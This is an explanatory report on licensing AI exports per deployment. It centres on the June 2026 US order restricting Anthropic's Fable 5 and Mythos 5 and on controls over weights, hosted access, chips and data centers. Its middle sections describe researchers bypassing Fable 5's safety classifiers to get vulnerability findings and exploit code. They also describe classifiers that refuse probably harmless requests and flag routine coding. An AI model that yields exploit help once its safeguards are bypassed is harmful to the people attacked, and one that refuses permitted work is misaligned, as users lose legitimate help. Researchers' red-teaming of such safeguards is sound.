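# Licensing AI systems for foreign markets, one deployment at a time

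## What it means to license AI one deployment at a time

A deployment license is official permission for a named customer to use one AI system, at a named site or for a named purpose, on stated conditions. Governments have long licensed machine tools, encryption software and other goods with both civil and military uses in much the same way. The seller describes the sale, an official reviews it, and the seller may go ahead only on the terms the official sets. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licenses for foreign use of two models made by Anthropic. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, the most capable of their day.

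Most countries import their advanced AI, so they have a stake in how such licensing works. The National Law Review reported in mid-2026 that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier development and, by one count, all 50 of the top-ranked models. Exporting governments have mixed motives. US officials, for example, wanted allies to buy the technology but also feared its misuse. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists help with chemical or biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the dangers.

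The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of goods and technology with civil and military uses, applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no license. Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the exporter checks whether the EAR cover the item, then whether the control list and the country chart together require a license for that destination, and then whether a separate prohibition applies to the buyer or the use. If a license is required, the exporter looks for a license exception, a standing permission written into the regulations. BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which requires a license for exports that the general rules allow without one. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was such a letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export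 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### The alternatives

A ban makes the least work for officials, since nobody has to examine the customer. In its January 2025 rule, BIS kept a presumption of denial on advanced chips for countries under a US arms embargo, meaning that applications normally fail. But a buyer refused under a ban may find another supplier. Chinese developers release strong open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and use them to run or alter the model. By mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests among many models, according to the National Law Review. BIS had already allowed for this in 2025 by leaving uncontrolled any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight ones.

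A government can also allow exports without a license. The EAR have a catch-all class, EAR99, for items not on the control list, and many of these need no license for most buyers. Published software falls outside the regulations. License-free export costs nothing to administer and keeps customers loyal, but the government learns about a bad customer only after the export, if at all.

Another approach is to approve a whole product. BIS does something close to this with certain encryption products, some of which become eligible for a license exception once BIS has classified them, as its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* shows. This approach suits goods whose danger lies mostly in the goods themselves, but it is a poor fit for a general-purpose AI model. The same weights can be used to draft letters for a hospital or to look for flaws in a rival's network, and how they are used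 depends a good deal on who holds them and what safeguards surround them. Safeguards here are measures that stop misuse: refusals trained into the model, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts.

Under a standing approval, officials assess the buyer rather than each deployment. In July 2026 BIS kept its license requirement for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates but exempted a list of approved recipients. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the list includes Emirati government agencies, US companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, and two local firms, G42 and Core42. The exemption for the two local firms lasts 270 days, after which they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new opinion from BIS. Presumably it expires because a trusted buyer can change owners or take on customers that no official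 has reviewed, and a standing approval will cover them too unless it includes a limit.

Compared with these alternatives, licensing by deployment is slow and expensive because officials have to read every file. A provider with millions of accounts cannot submit a file for each, and it may not know who its users are. When the June 2026 order arrived, Anthropic had no means of admitting only US citizens, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to HSF Kramer. The method makes very little sense for individual subscriptions. It makes sense for large or sensitive deployments, where it lets a government approve a sale that it would otherwise have to refuse outright or allow without review. Real systems combine these approaches. Those on the UAE list have standing approval, while anyone else still has to apply case by case.

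### Exporting states and importing states

In an invented case used from here on, a US company sells a hospital group in the Philippines a model that reads scans and drafts discharge letters. The model runs in a data center in Malaysia that a Malaysian firm owns and operates. Both companies are providers, since the US company supplies the AI system and the Malaysian firm runs the data center.

Officials in Washington want to know whether foreigners will keep the system safe, including whether a thief or an employee could copy the weights out of the Malaysian data center and whether the hospital group might let somebody else use its account. Officials in Manila worry that a foreign supplier's system may be unsafe to use at home. They care whether it misreads scans, where the patients' records go, and whether the supply will last. At the G7 summit in June 2026, France's president, Emmanuel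 Macron, warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", and the National Law Review connects his remark with the Anthropic order. Malaysia also has an interest. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

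Each government can inspect a different part of the deployment. US officials can summon the US company and demand its test results, but the servers are in Malaysia, and BIS takes the host country's laws into account when it conducts checks abroad. Philippine officials can inspect the hospitals but cannot easily inspect the laboratory that trained the model. One government's permission also doesn't replace another's. Under the EAR, complying with US rules doesn't excuse a company from foreign law, and complying with foreign law doesn't excuse it from US rules. The hospital deployment could therefore need several approvals, and any one of the governments could stop it.

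### Weights, access and what counts as an export

The US company can serve the hospitals in two ways. The first is hosted access, where the weights stay on a provider's computers and doctors send requests over a network. The provider can watch how people use the model, tighten a filter overnight or close an account. The second is to install a copy of the weights on hardware that the hospital group controls. The provider can then do those things only if the hospital group cooperates, and the group can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

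The EAR's first definition of an export is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, which plainly covers sending the weights from Virginia to Malaysia. If the Malaysian firm then copied them to a server in Manila, that would be a reexport, a transmission from one foreign country to another. If the hospital group instead handed its Malaysian installation to an insurer in Kuala Lumpur, nothing would cross a border. But the EAR treat a change of end user or end use within one country as an in-country transfer, which can need its own license.

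A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in the company's Seattle office, the code counts as exported to India. BIS's *Deemed Exports* notes that US permanent residents are exempt. The same idea applies abroad, so if the Malaysian firm showed the code to a Thai technician, that would be a deemed reexport.

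Encryption changes when these rules apply. Unclassified technology or software can leave the country without counting as an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it and nobody deliberately stores it in a country in Country Group D:5, a BIS list that includes China, Russia and Iran. But anyone who passes on the key or other means of access, knowing that an unauthorized release will follow, needs the same kind of authorization as for the contents. For encrypted weights, the transfer that needs authorization may therefore be that of the key, months after the file has arrived.

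Export rules fit hosted access badly. Under the EAR, a "release" occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an exchange. A doctor in Manila who reads a draft letter on a screen hasn't seen the model's technology, source code or weights. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues that export control powers assume a discrete transfer of an identifiable item, whereas a hosted model is available continuously to anyone with an account. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity lay outside the EAR, since the seller sends the user no commodity, software or technology. It departed from that advice for AI chips in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and the firm doubts that the statute clearly allows everything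 in the new rule.

Every application also uses the terms "end user" and "end use." UA Little Rock defines the end user for its staff as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, as distinct from a forwarding agent or other intermediary. The end use is what that person intends to do with it. Both are usually easy to identify for a crate of machine parts. In the hospital case, however, the Malaysian firm receives the weights and the hospital group uses them, so a form with one line for "end user" leaves out a relevant party.

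### Five questions for the licensing officer

BIS tells exporters that five facts about a transaction determine their obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The list dates from 1996 and is still useful, but it needs some adjustment for an AI deployment. The officer handling the hospital file has to establish what the US company is supplying, who the suppliers are, who receives it, where it runs, and what happens when any of this changes.

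The file should describe what is supplied more precisely than "the model". It should include the version, whether the customer gets the weights or only access, and the safeguards that come with it, because a model with its filters and the same model without them are different products for the officer's purposes.

The EAR's five facts do not include the supplier. This makes sense for goods, because the supplier's role largely ends at delivery. But a provider of hosted AI keeps running the filters, reading the alerts and deciding whom to cut off for as long as the deployment lasts, so the officer is also approving the provider's competence. In the hospital case, this applies to two companies. The US company may have an excellent monitoring team and still depend on the Malaysian company's night shift to keep unauthorized people out of the server room.

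To find out who gets the system, a supplier has to look beyond the name on the contract. It does this through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, an inquiry into who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. BIS's question about what else the recipient does matters here because the hospital group might belong to a conglomerate with a defense business. Avoiding the facts doesn't protect a supplier, because BIS's definition of "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer knowledge from a person's willful avoidance of the facts.

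A single deployment can span several countries. The weights may be stored in Malaysia and the answers sent to the Philippines, while a backup copy or a remote administrator could be in a fourth country. The hardware may need its own license, since BIS now requires one for advanced chips going to Malaysia unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. The amount of hardware also helps a licensing officer judge whether the stated use is plausible. BIS measures a chip by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The Vanguard USA reports a calculation that equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or some 16,000 TPP per chip. A hospital group that wants 750 of them to draft discharge letters would need to explain why it needs so many. An officer who cannot visit the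 site may also ask for attestation, which is cryptographic proof from a chip of its own identity or of the software it is running.

The last question, about change, is the hardest, and none of BIS's five facts corresponds to it. A lathe is still the machine described on its license after ten years, but the hospital's model may get a new version within months, the customer may fine-tune it on its own records, and the Malaysian firm may change owners. US law partly addresses such changes. WilmerHale points out, in discussing chips already in a data center, that a shift from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a new transfer that needs authorization. Software keys are treated similarly. If BIS imposes a license requirement after the original sale, for example because the customer has been blacklisted, the next renewal key needs a license even though the first did not. Under either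 rule, the officer still has no way to tell whether safety test results from last month remain valid for the current model.

### Timeline, 2025–2026

BIS announced its AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, with controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, on the weights of the most capable closed models. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) records that on May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it. The text remained in the regulations for another year and a half. In mid-January 2026, a chip rule moved certain sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The order on Anthropic's models followed on June 12, 2026, and the UAE rule on July 14. On November 19, 2026, BIS issued its data center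 rule, which covers remote use of advanced chips. That rule also removed the worldwide licensing framework of January 2025, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

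## The June 2026 US license requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Before the US government stepped in, Anthropic itself chose who could use its strongest hacking-capable models. In April 2026, under a program called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could repair their own code before attackers had anything similar. On June 2 it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It looked for organizations whose code could cause widespread failures elsewhere if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* lists Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and South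 Korea among the countries involved.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a request that only just got through would still fall short of being dangerous. But a user who bypassed the classifiers completely would, in effect, have access to Mythos 5.

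Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. A single anonymous source close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

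### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including deemed exports, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, and gave the company roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, not peace treaty*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

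As the exporter, Anthropic was responsible for applying for a license. If the Philippine hospital group in the earlier example had been using Fable 5, it could not have applied itself, and Anthropic would have had to file on its behalf without knowing what would count in its favor. Six days later, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria the department would use to grant a license or rescind the requirement, how long each would take, and who would decide. The parts of Lutnick's later letters to Anthropic that reporters have quoted contain no such criteria.

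The order affected users unevenly. It did not cover the older Mythos Preview, and Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept access to that model, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which Anthropic had invited into Glasswing, learned that it would not get access. Parts of the US National Security Agency also lost Mythos 5, GovConWire reported, although the order was meant to keep the model from foreign intelligence services.

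### The Amazon report

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker only what was already available elsewhere, some of it from China.

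These are the company's own tests, though, and they cover only the examples in Amazon's report, so they can't show what a more determined user might have extracted with the same technique. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only on requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the classifiers refuse out of caution. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, supported the company in an open letter. The government's technical case is harder to judge because Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when the order arrived, and the House members were still asking for the underlying evaluations on June 18.

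### Diversion to foreign military intelligence

Lutnick's stated reason was broader than one jailbreak. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain and use the models, according to the copy of the letter that Reuters saw. One of the letter's two legal grounds was an EAR provision that allows BIS to send an is-informed letter where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion, meaning that an item ends up with a user or a use that the government would not have allowed.

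US officials may also have been worried about Anthropic's customers. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that they were concerned Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A better filter on Fable 5 would not address this concern, since Glasswing partners received Mythos with fewer filters. The concern would help explain why the government later reviewed Mythos users by name, starting with Americans. However, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that the China connection rests on anonymous sources.

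Officials also say they first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). According to the administration, the company had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) did not dispute that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. It argued that this power should be exercised through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, and that the order met none of these criteria. It added that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release a new one, because every safeguard in use has some narrow weakness.

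The complaint about process has substantial support. The second legal ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The House members asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the section calls for. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Lawyers also doubted that using a hosted model is an export.

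The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. But it found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a license for every foreign person. The objection seems right, since the letter treated a Canadian paralegal and a Chinese intelligence officer alike. But a narrower order would also have been difficult to obey, because a service that cannot tell Canadians from Americans is unlikely to detect an intelligence officer using a rented account.

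### The list of June 26

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying he had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He listed the partners in an annex. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide the model to those organizations, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

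The annex covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and many already belonged to Glasswing, according to a Reuters source in ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the approved group was entirely American. A French bank therefore could not use Mythos 5, but the clause on foreign employees allowed a French engineer at a listed American bank to use it.

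Fable 5 stayed blocked, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5, which came back first. That order makes more sense if the danger depends mostly on the user rather than on the model alone, because officials could examine a list of 100 institutions but had no way to examine the public.

This was the first time a government had approved access to an AI model customer by customer, though Lutnick did so by lifting the license requirement for named recipients, not by issuing licenses. The published passages identify the customers but don't limit what they may do with the model or where they may run it. The annex is therefore closer to the UAE list of approved recipients than to a full deployment license. Commerce did not explain its choices. John Coleman, legislative counsel at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objected that nobody knew how officials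 had picked the companies or why they had left out everyone else.

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction that day at the government's request, without an order. It held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 models and released them first to a small group of partners. Semafor called these partners government-approved, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, so it is unclear whether officials could veto a partner. The company called the arrangement a short-term step toward wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers."

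OpenAI's voluntary restriction had the same effect on a company left off the list as Anthropic's compulsory one, but it would be harder to challenge. A customer refused GPT-5.6 could object only to OpenAI's own decision, whereas Legion LegalTech could ask a court to strike down Lutnick's letter.

### Withdrawal on June 30

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks they "now presented," as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

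The main technical change Anthropic has described is a new classifier trained to catch the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not give a rate for these, so outsiders can't tell how much useful work the classifier disrupts. The 99 percent figure covers only one known technique, so it gives little idea of how well the safeguards would hold up against a new one.

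The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong." If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the department's own testers thought highly of the same safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order.

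The new classifier did not address nationality, and foreigners regained Fable 5 without a new identity check. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns about foreign access. Either officials had come to think the remaining risk acceptable, or the commitments that came with the withdrawal partly addressed their concerns.

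Lutnick's letter contained three commitments, according to Reuters' account in DW:

- Anthropic would proactively detect and address security risks.
- It would cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

CAISI could check part of the first by attacking the safeguards and seeing whether Anthropic fixes the weaknesses it finds. Outside researchers can do some of this too, through a program Anthropic opened for reporting jailbreaks in Fable 5. But the reported terms set no deadline or threshold for "proactively", so two honest inspectors could disagree about whether the company had complied.

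Commerce can judge the second commitment from its own dealings with the company, though the public cannot. The third is the hardest to verify because Anthropic holds the account records. Officials would notice an omission only if a victim, another company or an intelligence agency told them about the attack. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, and an auditor with access could compare it with the company's reports, but none of the reported terms provides for an auditor.

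Anthropic also published its own, longer list of promises. It said it would give government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a common industry standard. Early access is the easiest promise to verify because the government knows whether it received a model before launch. The full terms of the settlement remain largely unknown, as an opinion piece in Mint, *Why America's AI policy mustn’t be opaque*, complained. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and his department, which negotiated the commitments, would make that judgment.

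### Foreign users of Mythos after the order

From June 30, Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to anyone abroad, but foreign partners still had to wait. The company said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to the other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as still blocking allies from the most powerful models. Consultation between the company and the government had taken over much of the license requirement's role.

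On August 21, Anthropic announced a further expansion of Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government." The expansion focused on defenders of critical infrastructure who meet strict security controls, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic also made Mythos 5 available through its code-scanning product, Claude Security, for customers it would not trust with the model itself. Claude Security returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs without letting the customer prompt the model directly. A foreign hospital could have its software checked this way without getting direct access to Mythos.

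ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the clearest case of a foreign organization gaining access after the order. On September 10, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that this came more than three months after Anthropic had agreed in principle to give it access, whereas ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The export order caused part of the delay, but the two sides had also spent months negotiating the form of access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defense.

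By then Anthropic had launched a newer model, Mythos 5.1, on September 1 for approved partners only, and ENISA did not have it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos 5, was also left out of the pre-release testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model to the institute but gave it to similar US organizations. It is not publicly known whether the US government had asked for this.

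The selection criteria became much clearer in October, when Anthropic extended its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) to Mythos 5.1. The program now covers Mythos 5.2 as well, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as available to vetted organizations, with a separate program for life scientists. Security applicants choose among three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who qualifies | User limit |
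|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals who pass an identity check and describe their security work | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems to test them, and building the tools for this | Organizations with evidence of professional testing experience and stricter internal security | 75 |
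| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations that can show they are authorized to test such systems and need more than the tier below | 25 |

Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems, and selling a service to others requires a separate application. These terms are closer to a deployment license than anything reported from Lutnick's letters, since they name the customer, limit the purpose and set security conditions. But Anthropic issues the approval, and may withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

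The published criteria don't require users to be American. Passports and national identity cards count as identification, and a testing firm can qualify through CHECK, a British government accreditation scheme. The US government is still directly involved only in the top tier, where Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government" and promises no decision date. Neither has published grounds for refusing foreign applicants to that tier. Anthropic doesn't publish the names of approved organizations, so the number of foreign users of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 is unknown.

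## Choosing what needs a license: weights, access, chips or data centers

A license requirement for AI can cover the model weights, the use of a hosted model, the chips, or the computing power that a data center rents out. The choice determines who has to seek a license. In the hospital example, a rule on weights would apply to the US company that made the model, while a rule on chips would apply to whoever shipped the servers to Malaysia. Neither rule would cover a doctor in Manila who sends the model a request. US officials have tried all four approaches since January 2025, and in October 2026 China proposed a combination of its own.

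### Model weights

In January 2025 BIS added entry 4E091 to the US control list. It covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations (individual calculations). BIS did not think any existing model had reached that level but expected the most advanced models to reach it soon, according to Mondaq (2025). Later fine-tuning counted toward the total, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by training in stages. The model's architecture and supporting code did not necessarily fall under the entry.

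Exporters would have needed a license for every country. Companies headquartered in a group of low-risk countries could have used a license exception, but BIS would normally have refused applications for most other destinations. BIS also extended the requirement to some weights trained abroad, using a foreign direct product rule, which gives it authority over certain foreign-made items produced with US technology or equipment. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in São Paulo would have needed US permission to send the weights to Argentina.

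Published weights were exempt, and so were some closed models built on them. If a company privately trained an open-weight model further, the result was exempt as long as the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training total, whichever was higher. For example, if the open model had taken 9.5 × 10^25 operations and the company added 10^25, the resulting model would be over the threshold, at 1.05 × 10^26, but still exempt.

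Weights suit export law fairly well, since sending a file abroad is clearly an export and few developers have files worth controlling. But the number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. It also doesn't reflect the model's safeguards, so 4E091 would presumably have put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same class.

The entry did not cover hosted access either. If the hospital's model had been above the threshold, the US company probably could not have gotten a license to install it in the Malaysian firm's data center, but it could have served the same doctors from Virginia without a license.

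BIS never enforced 4E091. On November 19, 2026, it removed the entry along with the foreign direct product rule for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Unpublished weights presumably remain subject to the EAR as an unlisted item, which leaves BIS to rely on its restrictions on particular users and on letters to individual companies. Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, BIS could also list models with those features under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Every developer would then know which models were covered, whereas the June letter named two models and gave other companies no information about theirs.

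### Hosted access

Licensing access would cover the doctor in Manila, who never holds the weights or a chip, but it has the weakest legal basis of the four approaches, largely because of BIS's own advice. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website when the June 2026 order contradicted them.

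The two legal grounds in the order do not resolve the conflict. The first is the power over emerging technologies in section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act. To use it, Commerce has to show that a model is "technology", which the act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified the item. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and cannot have been written with AI models in mind.

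The other ground, the military-intelligence provision in section 744.22(b) of the EAR, applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so it depends on an export taking place. BIS has well-established power to send is-informed letters, but according to Just Security, BIS has typically used them for dealings with specific parties that may be involved with weapons of mass destruction.

The government has a better argument if it focuses on what the model produces than if it treats every session as an export. Mayer Brown suggests a narrow reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive output and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. If Mythos 5 writes working attack code for a user in another country, the code crosses a border and might itself be controlled technology. But this argument would justify licensing only some of the model's answers,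 and would not cover a discharge letter for a patient in Manila, for example.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to items as well as their export, reexport and transfer, and issue licenses and impose penalties for such access. According to WilmerHale, BIS had urged Congress to pass it. Opponents of the June order can fairly ask why BIS wanted a power it claimed to have already, but an agency may ask for explicit authority simply to avoid being sued.

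The bill has not become law. In late November, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) still described it as having passed only the House. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defense bill, but the Remote Access Security Act is not among the three named in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. If the act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, it may not settle the status of hosted models. Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips, and it's unclear whether sending a question to a model counts as remote access to an item.

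A court could also have decided the question in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion, which makes software for litigators, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, calling the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", as Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports. According to *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026), Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. Commerce withdrew the order a week after the filing. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims by July 7, so the case ended without a ruling. The next provider to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty and may well prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did, because it could lose its foreign customers long before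 a judge ruled.

### Chips

Chips cause fewer legal problems because they are physical goods, and shipping one abroad is an export by any definition. The main category on the US control list, 3A090.a, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more if the chip also has high performance for its size, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Nvidia's H200, a common chip for AI data centers, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

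Many such chips are made in Taiwan and never pass through the United States. A separate foreign direct product rule brings them under the EAR, and BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach when it removed most of the January 2025 framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The simplest trigger for a chip license is the destination. BIS already required licenses for China and many other countries, and on November 19, 2026, it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. The requirement applies whatever the chips will be used for. If the Malaysian firm in the hospital example orders a single server of H200s, its supplier needs a license, even if the server will only draft discharge letters. A US cloud company with a data center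 nearby could receive the same server without a license, as long as the supplier reports the sale to BIS.

A shipping license controls where a chip goes but not who uses it over a network. From 2023 on, Chinese companies that could not buy the best US chips could apparently rent time on them in neighboring countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Some of those chips may have been smuggled into China, but Chinese companies had little need for smuggling if they could openly rent the same computing power.

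### Computing power in data centers

The rule of November 19, 2026, was a response to this rental business. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data center if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in that group, including China, Russia, Haiti and Zimbabwe. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore restricted too.

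A Chinese company can rent up to 757 H200s without triggering the requirement. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them total 11,984,824, just below the 12 million threshold. One more chip would bring the total to 12,000,656. At the usual eight chips per server, 757 chips fill just under 95 servers.

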